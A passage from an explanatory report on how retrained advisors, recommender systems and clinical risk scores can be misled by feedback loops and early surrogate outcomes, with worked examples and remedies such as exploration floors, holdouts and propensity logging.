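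At the clinic, the halving sequence approaches a stable policy of giving everyone injections. Under that policy, no exercise results would enter the log, so nothing in it would lead retraining to change the policy, even though patients would lose an average of 2 points each. An advisor that no longer changes with retraining is therefore not necessarily a successful one.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

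*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by what the decision changes, and simulates each one in a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. The table adds what each loop could look like at the clinic.

| Loop | What the recommendation changes | Possible example at the clinic | Result in the simulation |
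|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the service | Patients who want exercise go elsewhere | One group fell from half of all users to 9% |
| Individual | The person | Patients come to prefer quick relief | Users' interests polarised |
| Feature | The information about the person | Past injections make a patient look suited to another | An initial measurement bias disappeared |
| Model | Which results enter the training data | Fewer exercise results reach the log | Errors disappeared quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
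| Outcome | The measured result | Patients report more relief because the clinic recommended the treatment | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The halving sequence is a model loop, which arises whenever an advisor learns only from the options it chose. A sampling loop can make it worse. If patients who would do well with exercise stop coming, even assigning treatments to the remaining patients by coin toss will underestimate the value of exercise for the people the clinic used to treat.

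Two of the simulated loops corrected themselves. In the feature loop, new, accurate information about users' interests gradually replaced the biased information. In the model loop, random noise led the system to recommend the item to a few users in the neglected group, and their clicks corrected its predictions. Both corrections required the system to keep getting accurate results from the neglected group. The simulations show what can happen from particular starting conditions, so they do not predict how a real service will behave.

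### When retraining corrects itself

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes the strongest case for retraining. Hardt assumes that an outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a part that the model's own prediction causes, such as extra views from a prominent position. Retraining then follows the rule

next prediction = (α · quality + β · current prediction) / (1 + δ)

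α and β are the strengths of the two parts. δ is a penalty on large predictions, which engineers can choose. If β is between 0 and 1 + δ, the starting error shrinks by the same proportion in every round.

Suppose clicks depend 10% on quality and 90% on the current prediction, with no penalty. Item A has a quality of 8 and item B a quality of 6, but the model starts by predicting 4 for A and 10 for B. B's false lead of 6 shrinks to 5.2 after one retraining and 4.5 after two. A is ahead after 14 retrainings, and the predictions eventually settle at the true values of 8 and 6. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty, or rescaling the predictions after each round, makes retraining converge on the right ranking even if the model's influence is much stronger than this.

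The result assumes unlimited data in each round and that every kind of case keeps appearing. The ranking can also be wrong if the model influences some items more than others. For example, if quality contributes 1 point to A and 0.8 to B, but β is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, the predictions settle at 2 for A and 4 for B. Hardt gives proofs but no experiments.

For missing outcomes, the most important condition is that the stable signal has to be in the recorded outcome. In the clinic's log, that signal is 6 points of pain relief for the injection and 4 for exercise, so retraining that worked exactly as Hardt describes would settle on ranking the injection above exercise.

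Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, examine what happens when a model stops receiving some results. In their simplest example, adapted here to a lender, everyone would repay a loan. The lender's model has one setting, which raises the predicted repayment rate for a rare type of applicant and lowers it equally for the common type. With full data, the best setting is zero, which treats both types alike. But at any setting above zero, the lender accepts only the rare type, who make up 10% of applicants. They all repay, so retraining raises the setting to its maximum. The lender keeps rejecting the other 90%, even though the predictions don't affect whether anyone would repay.

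Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants in each. A method that reuses data from earlier rounds did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants. A doubly robust estimator became unstable, possibly because a fixed cut-off gives rejected applicants no chance of acceptance. The researchers' own method assigns each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment rates, based on similar accepted applicants, and trains for the worst case. This method came closest to the result with full data. However, using it requires knowing how much repayment can differ between similar people, which can't be learned from accepted cases alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated this from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

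An advisor is therefore likely to correct itself if it keeps getting results for every option, those results rank the options correctly, and its own influence does not favour one of them. At the clinic, the results rank exercise incorrectly from the start, and after enough rounds of retraining the advisor stops getting results for it.

### Remedies and their costs

#### A floor on how often the advisor tries each option

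An exploration floor is a minimum probability of choosing each option. If the clinic sets a floor of 10%, at least 100 patients in every 1,000 will get exercise, even if its recorded average is poor. The standard error of their pain scores stays at or below 0.3, and the clinic gets about 20 late results per round.

The floor harms some patients if the neglected option is worse. If the injection were better by 2 points overall, 100 patients would lose 2 points each, or 0.2 points averaged over all patients. Applying the floor only to patients for whom both treatments are reasonable would reduce this loss. The advisor should choose at random among those patients so that the comparison stays fair.

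*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes two ways to make trials cheaper. The first is to limit how far the system may depart from its usual decisions. The second is to try a smaller action, such as offering an internship instead of a permanent job. At the clinic, this might be a two-week exercise course, which would cost less than a full programme but reveal even less about late benefits. Smaller trials therefore suit options whose value appears quickly.

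#### Follow-up where results are scarce

The clinic can get more late results without changing anyone's treatment. In the third round, following up 20% of patients means 200 calls, which reach 15 exercise patients and 185 injection patients. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.8. If the clinic instead calls all 75 exercise patients and a random 125 injection patients, the same number of calls reduces the standard error to 0.44.

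Analysts then need to weight the answers when they average across the whole clinic. This is probably the best first remedy, because it costs little and exposes nobody to a worse treatment. It works only while some patients still get exercise, so the clinic also needs to keep a minimum share of patients on it.

#### Randomised holdouts

A randomised holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays on an older policy, or on none, for comparison. It tests everything that retraining has changed, whereas a floor preserves evidence about one option. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients stay on the clinic's original policy, under which 30% get exercise. By the fourth round, these 200 patients have 0.52 fewer points of recorded pain relief than the others, but 0.52 more points of total benefit.

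If the clinic could measure total benefit for everyone, and total benefit had a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of this difference would be 0.24. With a 20% sample it would be 0.53, so the clinic would have to combine several rounds. If the clinic measured only pain relief in the holdout, retraining would wrongly appear to have helped.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large a holdout should be when its purpose is to train the next risk score. If n of N people are in the holdout, the total cost is

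cost = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here k₁ is the loss to each person who goes without the score, and k₂(n) is the loss to each remaining person from errors in a score trained on n people. Suppose N is 10,000, k₁ is 1 point and k₂(n) is 36/n. The best holdout then has 600 people, and the total loss is 1,164 points. The total is 1,464 with 300 people and 1,264 with 900, so a holdout that is too large is safer than one that is too small. In this example, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a larger service needs to hold out a smaller share of its users.

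Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also argue that people who received a score but no treatment cannot substitute for a holdout, because the score may already have influenced the decision not to treat them. Whether it is acceptable to withhold a score from patients depends on what they would lose.

#### Logged propensities and versions

Recording the propensity of each choice lets analysts combine rounds in which the advisor followed different policies. Suppose better nursing raises everyone's pain relief by 0.5 points each round, and most exercise patients in the combined log come from the early rounds while most injection patients come from the later ones. A simple comparison over four rounds would show the injection ahead by about 2.4 points instead of the true 2. Weighting by the propensities from each round removes this error.

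In *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026) recommend also logging the model version, its prediction, the rule that turned the prediction into an action, and any human override. The difficulty is mainly organisational, because separate systems often hold these records. Xie and colleagues stress that even a complete record is not enough to show what the actions caused. Estimating those effects also requires assumptions or deliberate variation in the choices, such as a floor provides.

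#### Added noise to detect feedback

A team may not know whether its advisor's predictions affect later data at all. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose a test:

1. Add a small random number to each prediction before using it, and log that number.
2. After the next round of data arrives, calculate a new prediction for each case.
3. Measure whether cases that received a higher random number now have higher predictions.

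The random numbers have no other connection to the cases, so any relation must be feedback. If each extra point in today's prediction adds b points to tomorrow's, the standard error of the estimate of b is

standard error = s / (σ · √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the new predictions, σ is that of the added noise, and n is the number of cases. With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, a service with 50,000 cases gets a standard error of 0.02, while a clinic with 1,000 gets 0.16. More noise gives a clearer answer but makes the recommendations worse. Wager and colleagues tried the method on search-engine logs to which they had added simulated feedback, and recovered its general shape. They did not test it on naturally occurring feedback.

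Hardt offers a test that doesn't require adding noise. In the two-item example, B's lead shrank by 0.8 points in the first round and 0.72 in the second, and the ratio of the second change to the first is β, or 0.9. The calculation is reliable only if nothing else changed between rounds. Both tests can show that the advisor influences its own data, but not whether it is learning from the right outcome.

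Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, suggest basing the level of intervention on how strongly predictions shape outcomes and how serious the effects are. An audio service might only need to guarantee neglected options a small share of recommendations, while a treatment advisor usually justifies more follow-up and closer review.

### What to monitor between rounds

| Check after each round | Sign of trouble |
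|---|---|
| Share of cases that get each option, by type of case | It keeps falling although the option's estimated outcome has not changed |
| Number of late results for each option | Too few to detect a difference that would change the decision |
| Time since the advisor last chose each option | It has stopped choosing a plausible option for some type of case |
| Holdout compared with everyone else | Newer policies do better on the training outcome but worse on other outcomes |

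A falling share is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the advisor is making a mistake. Exercise's recorded average stays at 4 while its share falls by seven-eighths, and the same would happen if exercise really were worse and the advisor were phasing it out gradually. The last check can tell these cases apart as long as the clinic measures function and confidence in the holdout.

A model's average results can improve even as it abandons good options. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on games in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown pay-offs. Training improved their overall results but made them more likely to stop choosing the best option for the rest of a 300-round game. In most games, they chose it either almost always or very rarely. A real team does not know which option is best, so it has to track every plausible one.

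The clinic can also set a limit before it starts retraining. For example, it could refuse any cut to an option's share that would leave fewer than 36 expected late results per round, the number needed for an average with a standard error of 0.5. With 20% follow-up, this rule would have blocked the first cut, from 300 exercise patients to 150. If the clinic followed up every exercise patient, the rule would let the share fall to 38 in 1,000 but no further.

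## Recommender systems: how often early metrics pick the wrong option

The imaginary clinic shows how relying on an early metric can lead to the wrong choice, but not how often this happens. Large online platforms have the best evidence, because they test thousands of changes on randomly chosen users and keep some tests running for months. *Evaluating for the long term* summarises a 2026 workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities compared their experience. Their typical problem was using a test of about a week to predict how a ranking change would affect the number of daily users six months later.

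### Reversals are rare in ordinary tests

Most participants did not think effects often change sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals are more interesting to read about. Microsoft looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none. Effects do change in size, though. A notification badge at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% in the long run.

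The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined tests that compared 1,098 new versions of personalisation algorithms with the existing version. They used each member's first 14 days of data on a measure to predict that member's 63-day average on the same measure. About 95% of the time, the predictions led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data.

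That figure is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always answering "no difference" would have been right 79% of the time. The two-week method found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases. If both shares are right, the two methods agreed in at most 92.5% of cases.

Suppose 100 changes are worth launching, judging by their 63-day results. At the rates Zhang and colleagues report, a team using the two-week method would miss 35 of them and launch about 17 others that had no significant benefit after 63 days. In their study, none of the changes selected by this method turned out to be significantly harmful.

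Zhang and colleagues conclude that short tests are probably worth these errors. A platform would need about 53% more tests to find as many good changes, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. The extra tests make up for the errors if the 35 missed changes are a random selection of the good ones. If they are mostly changes whose benefits grow slowly, more two-week tests will miss the same kind, and the platform will end up with changes that bring quick benefits. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is the case.

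Google's results are similar. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) used about 300 month-long experiments to design a blend of fast metrics, then tested it on more than 500 later experiments. The long-term outcome was the number of daily users in the last week of an experiment. When that number changed significantly, the blend detected the change 72% of the time and never indicated the wrong direction. In other analyses, it indicated the wrong direction in fewer than 1% of experiments. Even a 1% rate would mean 100 wrong signals a year at a platform that runs 10,000 experiments annually, and some platforms run ten times as many.

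### Why the early version of the target is hard to beat

Workshop participants broadly agreed that an autosurrogate, the early effect on the target metric itself, is often hard to improve on. This is partly because the target includes the early data. Netflix's target was an average over 63 days, and the first 14 days make up 22% of it. The participants also mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the target metric, which is easier than estimating the size of an effect. Simplicity matters too, because colleagues lose trust in a complicated index if nobody can explain why it moved.

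The late figure includes the early period, so it can hide a reversal. Suppose a change adds a minute of viewing a day for two weeks, then removes a quarter of a minute a day for the next seven weeks. The average effect over the 63 days is still slightly positive, so a comparison like Netflix's would count the early metric as correct.

Autosurrogates do poorly when the target event is rare, such as booking a holiday, or when a company can raise revenue now by making the service less pleasant. They can also miss small effects. Of the 70 metrics that Zito and colleagues compared, the early number of daily users had the highest correlation with the later number, but was the least likely to show a significant effect. It detected about 40% of the long-term changes, while the blend detected 72%.

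Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, express this trade-off in a formula:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and those on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in one experiment, and signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy.

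Suppose daily visits have an r of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while clicks have an r of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.56. Clicks are then the better metric, scoring 0.4 against 0.3 for visits. With ten times as many users, both ratios fall to a tenth, and visits score 0.67 against 0.49 for clicks. A small company therefore has a sound statistical reason to rely on quick metrics that are less closely related to its real goal.

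### Learning a surrogate from past experiments

Analysts usually build a surrogate index from individual users' records. The workshop participants preferred to learn from finished experiments where they could, as Hartog and colleagues did at DoorDash.

The main worry about individual records was confounding, because people with plenty of free time tend to use a service a lot both now and in six months. Researchers at the music service Pandora compared several methods based on such records with the results of a 21-month advertising experiment. The methods' estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. Even so, two organisations at the workshop reported that surrogates built from user records usually led to the right launch decisions.

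Past experiments can also mislead because the same users supply both the early and the late figures, so a test group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will score higher on both. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true early and late effects had a correlation of only 0.2, but the noise had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects would then have a correlation of about 0.53. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

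*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to estimate the total gain from different launch rules. A new metric learned from experiments did better than the company's existing one, and Netflix adopted it.

A surrogate of this kind is reliable only for changes similar to those in the past experiments. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60, then starts sending users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60.

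### Changes that did reverse

Participants named three areas where reversals are more common: content quality and relevance, heavy monetisation in games, and pricing. The published cases mostly concern quality and relevance:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower activity after two years |
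| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was above the control group's after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered by three months and was above the holdout's |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |

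The biggest effects of the first test, the minimal integrity holdout, came through clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. With fewer terms pushing such posts down, people saw more of them and were more active by most measures. A team that decided after one month would have concluded that the quality terms were a mistake. The notification and YouTube tests show the opposite error, abandoning a good change because its drawbacks appear before its benefits.

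These cases come from leaked documents, company posts and books, most of which omit the size of the later effect. They are good evidence that reversals happen, but not of their size.

The holdout may also understate the harm from removing quality terms for everyone, because a small test group gives publishers little reason to change what they produce. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, says publishers told the company that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of. He adds that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse metrics now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

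In games, aggressive selling can raise revenue until players leave. The workshop summary cites no published experiment on this, so the claim is based on the participants' experience.

Airbnb found that short price tests can give results with the wrong sign because of the delay between booking and stay. For example, a price cut in May might sell August nights that would otherwise have sold at full price in July. A test that ends in May counts the extra bookings but not the later ones they replaced. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) identifies a different cause, which running the test for longer would not fix. Discounted listings can take bookings from listings in the comparison group. In the paper's model, this could produce a result with the wrong sign in every Airbnb market examined.

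### Quality, engagement and retention

Reversals are common in content quality partly because low-quality items often attract high engagement. At the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, several participants had found the conflict between quality and engagement to be strongest for political and health content. One internal Facebook analysis found that users rated the posts that reached the most people "bad for the world" more often than average.

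The relation between quality and predicted engagement is hard to measure from a log, because a feed shows only items that its ranking system scored highly. Poor-quality items need higher predicted engagement than good ones to appear. The two can therefore look negatively related among the items shown even if they are unrelated among all available items. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but participants thought there was often enough other evidence of a real conflict between the two.

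Engagement still has some value as a signal. Several platforms have kept randomly chosen users on feeds mostly in date order, and those users spent less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. In 2020, such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. At Twitter, a group kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

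These tests compared chronological feeds with the platforms' complete ranking systems, which include quality terms, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The quality terms probably explain why people with chronological feeds saw 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram.

Some kinds of engagement are more informative about retention than others. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Workshop participants had also found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to matter more for retention. An organisation that can't yet measure a late outcome can therefore improve its log by giving less weight to the most casual reactions.

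### What the low reversal rate leaves out

Two months is too short to reveal many of these effects. According to the 2026 workshop, a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady proportional rate, about 15% of it is visible after one week, 28% after two and 77% after 63 days. At Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and one year. Netflix compared results at two weeks with results at two months, so it could not have detected a reversal that took as long as either of Facebook's.

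The tests that run for months are also a selected sample. Platforms usually stop tests when the effects are very large, especially if they are clearly bad, and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. A change that hurts metrics at first and improves them later is therefore unlikely to stay in a test long enough to show the improvement.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a platform tests 1,000 changes, and half look good early while half look bad. If the early result later reverses for 2% of the good-looking changes and 15% of the bad-looking ones, the overall reversal rate is 8.5%. But if the platform continues only 100 of the good-looking tests and 10 of the bad-looking ones, it can expect to see 3.5 reversals in 110 tests, or about 3%. Experts could therefore see few reversals even if reversals were fairly common. According to the workshop summary, systematic public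 evidence is scarce.

The Netflix result may not apply to other kinds of service either. Netflix chooses its own catalogue, so its algorithms probably encounter less clickbait than those of a platform where anyone can post. Its tests also compared whole algorithms, whereas an advisor chooses between individual items. Thumbtack's signal, for example, ranked five notification messages in almost the reverse of their later order.

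Retention is the platform's goal but may not be the user's. Jonathan Stray, one of the 2024 workshop's organisers, reasonably argues in the interview with Hendrix that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something from it. But the owner of the smart pantry also kept returning for crisps they wanted to eat less of. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change intended to promote "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group held out from it for six months.

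Early and late viewing are both recorded outcomes. Even if the option with more early viewing also had more late viewing in every test, it could still do worse on an unrecorded outcome, such as whether people think they spent their time well.

### How OneRec-V2 learns from its users

OneRec-V2 is a recommender built by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, whose two main feeds have 400 million daily users. Its training, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), relies on quick signals. The system first learns to predict the videos that appear in users' feeds. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to make it favour videos that get a good reaction.

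The main signal is playing time. Long videos play for longer, so the engineers compare each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If someone watches a 40-second video for longer than they watched 80% of similar ones, that viewing scores 0.8. The top quarter of scores in each training batch count as +1, and videos the user marked "dislike" count as −1. Training at this stage ignores everything else. A video that taught someone something useful in five seconds would probably have no effect, because its playing time is short and nobody disliked it.

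Some training examples come from OneRec's own recommendations, and the log includes their propensities. Others come from Kuaishou's older system, which is too complex for engineers to recover the propensities, so training treats those examples as if they needed no correction. Adding OneRec's own recommendations to the training data improved most results. Video views on the main app went from 0.9% below the previous version's level to 0.7% above it, and comments went from 5% below to 6.4% above.

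The training signal affected what the system learned to promote. In another test on the main app, training on playing time and dislikes raised comments by 0.9%, while training on a model that combined several predicted reactions raised them by 15.5%. Time spent in the app rose by about 0.3% with either method.

Kuaishou tested the final version for one week on 5% of its traffic. Time spent rose by 0.47% in the main app and 0.74% in the lighter version. A seven-day retention measure, the longest-term outcome reported, rose by 0.07% and 0.03%, respectively. The engineers acknowledge that they used rules to link short-term and long-term returns rather than training the system directly on long-term value.

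In that test, the new system handled only about a quarter of the group's traffic. When it handled all the traffic for a separate 1% group, comments on the main app rose by 29%, but views of newly posted videos fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on the lighter one. The engineers call this drop a critical challenge. It could start a feedback loop like the one that led the clinic's advisor to neglect exercise.

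## Clinical systems: recorded endpoints, treatment advice and retrained risk scores

Hospitals can't experiment on patients as freely as platforms do on users, so much of the evidence about clinical systems comes from old records, simulations and mathematical proofs. This evidence covers treatment advisors and risk scores. A treatment advisor learns from what happened to earlier patients and recommends what to do. A risk score only predicts an outcome, such as death or a heart attack, and a doctor decides how to respond.

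The main problem for treatment advisors is missing outcomes, because designers must choose an endpoint to maximise and hospital databases record few endpoints. Risk scores can have this problem too, but they are also affected by changed outcomes. Doctors who act on a prediction may prevent the event or cause it, and the log then accurately records an outcome that the prediction helped to produce.

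### The AI Clinician and its reward

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The team developed the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units at one teaching hospital. Every four hours, for up to three days, the system uses 48 measurements to place the patient in one of 750 states, then picks one of 25 combinations of doses. In training, it received a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a penalty if not.

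In their 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explain why they did not use blood pressure, which would have been a much quicker signal. Earlier trials had found that treatments aimed at improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could worsen survival. They add that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. These are real cases of a misleading surrogate, and they support the choice of a later endpoint.

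When the team tested the system on 79,073 admissions elsewhere, it used death in hospital as the endpoint because the second database did not include 90-day survival. In the first database, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days but only 11.3% died in hospital, so death in hospital leaves out roughly 40% of the deaths that the advisor had learned to prevent.

The team estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' policy at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. The system recommended less fluid than doctors gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

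This last finding is weak evidence that the recommendations were better. A patient who is recovering well needs no vasopressor, so the doctor's dose and the system's recommended dose easily match. A patient who is getting worse may receive large doses, which can differ more from the recommendation. Patients whose doses were close to the recommendation may have survived more often because they were less ill.

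The estimate of 84.5 is also fragile, because the advisor makes many decisions for each patient and the propensity weights for successive decisions multiply. A typical patient's record covered about 14 decisions. If doctors had chosen the recommended doses half the time, independently at each step, about one patient in 16,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout, or about five people in the test database. In roughly a third of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action for no more than 5% of patients.

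*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, 2019) applied the same kind of estimate to a policy of giving nobody any drugs. In most runs, that policy scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They also pointed out that their system recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, which is a fair answer to the charge that it had simply learned to withhold treatment. But a method that overrates one policy because of who received the treatment could overrate others for the same reason. Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for use on patients.

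### What survival leaves out

Ninety-day survival counts every survivor as an equal success, including those who leave intensive care with lasting weakness or memory problems. More recent work has not necessarily used fuller endpoints. The 2025 vasopressin rule of Kalimouttou and colleagues learned partly from readings such as blood pressure, which provide more frequent feedback but are the kind of short-term target that the AI Clinician's designers avoided.

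A patient-reported outcome is a patient's own account of symptoms or daily life, usually given in a questionnaire. A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Health economists convert the answers into a single score, on which 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. An advisor could learn from this score instead of survival alone.

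The choice of reward can change which treatment an advisor recommends. Suppose one treatment saves 80 of 100 patients, and the survivors' quality scores average 0.6. Another saves 79, and their scores average 0.7. An advisor trained on survival picks the first. With deaths counted as 0, the total quality scores are 48 and about 55, so an advisor trained on quality picks the second. Choosing either reward means taking a position on an ethical question, whether better health for 79 people is worth one life.

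Questionnaires also come only from survivors. Suppose treatment B saves everyone whom treatment A would save, in the same health, plus ten frailer people whose scores average 0.3:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors per 100 patients | 70 | 80 |
| Average score among survivors | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Total score, with deaths counted as 0 | 49 | 52 |

An advisor that learned only from completed questionnaires would choose A, even though ten more people die and nobody is better off. The clinic can correct this case of selective labels by including the deaths, but it is harder to correct for survivors who are too ill to fill in the form. A relative could answer for them, but may judge the patient's quality of life differently than the patient would.

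The back-pain programme of Piette and colleagues trained its advisor on step counts but judged the results by patients' own reports. Those reports give the team a chance to notice if the advisor learns the wrong thing, though they don't prevent it from doing so.

### Health costs as a measure of need

A risk score can predict its endpoint accurately and still misdirect care because the endpoint is the wrong one. The best-documented case is a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for a programme of extra help with complex health needs (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The score predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

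The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Removing the gap in illness at the cut-off would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

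To measure the effect of the label, the team trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the score's manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of cost and health. In national data, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score was 84% smaller with this version.

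The hospital's records already contained the outcome that mattered, but the training target left it out, so the repair needed no new data. The repair may still be incomplete because people with less access to care also receive fewer diagnoses, which means a count of diagnosed conditions probably understates their needs too.

### When earlier treatment hides the risk

A risk score can be misleading even before anyone uses it, because treatment had already changed the outcomes of many patients in its training data. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It rated people with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

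British GPs use the QRISK3 score to help decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The score predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers did not account for people starting statins during those ten years. Someone may therefore get a low score because similar people later began taking statins.

Including the treatment in the model does not necessarily help. PREDICT, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people, gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If her doctor changes the entry to "no medication" and leaves everything else the same, the figure drops to 11%. People on this medication are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model does not include, so the lower figure does not mean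 that she should stop taking her tablets.

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "prediction under interventions", in which developers estimate each patient's risk both with and without treatment. Suppose treatment would lower one patient's risk from 40% to 39% and another's from 20% to 10%. Doctors following an ordinary risk score would prioritize the first patient, although the second would benefit much more. Estimating both risks is as hard as comparing two treatments, and it fails for the same reason if the log omits why doctors chose one option over the other.

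### How a harmful model can look accurate

Once doctors start to use a risk score, hospitals usually monitor whether its predictions remain accurate. This check can give the wrong answer about whether the score helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple setting with two groups of patients, whose sizes stay the same. Before the hospital has the score, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, so treatment changes for exactly one group.

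Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those with a good predicted chance of living six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do. With invented numbers and 100 patients in each group, the results could be:

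| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 60 | 40 |
| Doctors treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 |

In this example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the new policy costs 20 lives and saves none.

A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half. For a model that makes only two different predictions,

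AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity here is the share of survivors for whom the model predicted better prospects. Specificity is the share of those who died for whom it predicted worse prospects. Under the old policy, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 who died had fast-growing ones, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 who died had fast-growing ones, which gives an AUC of 0.71. The AUC rises because the hospital has stopped helping patients with fast-growing tumours, so more of them die, as the model predicted.

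Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that this always happens if the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment helps both groups. They call a model harmful if it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment from a group that benefits or give it to a group that it harms. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on historical data, so good results in earlier validation studies don't rule out harm. In the team's numerical experiments, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 after deployment, without unusually large treatment effects.

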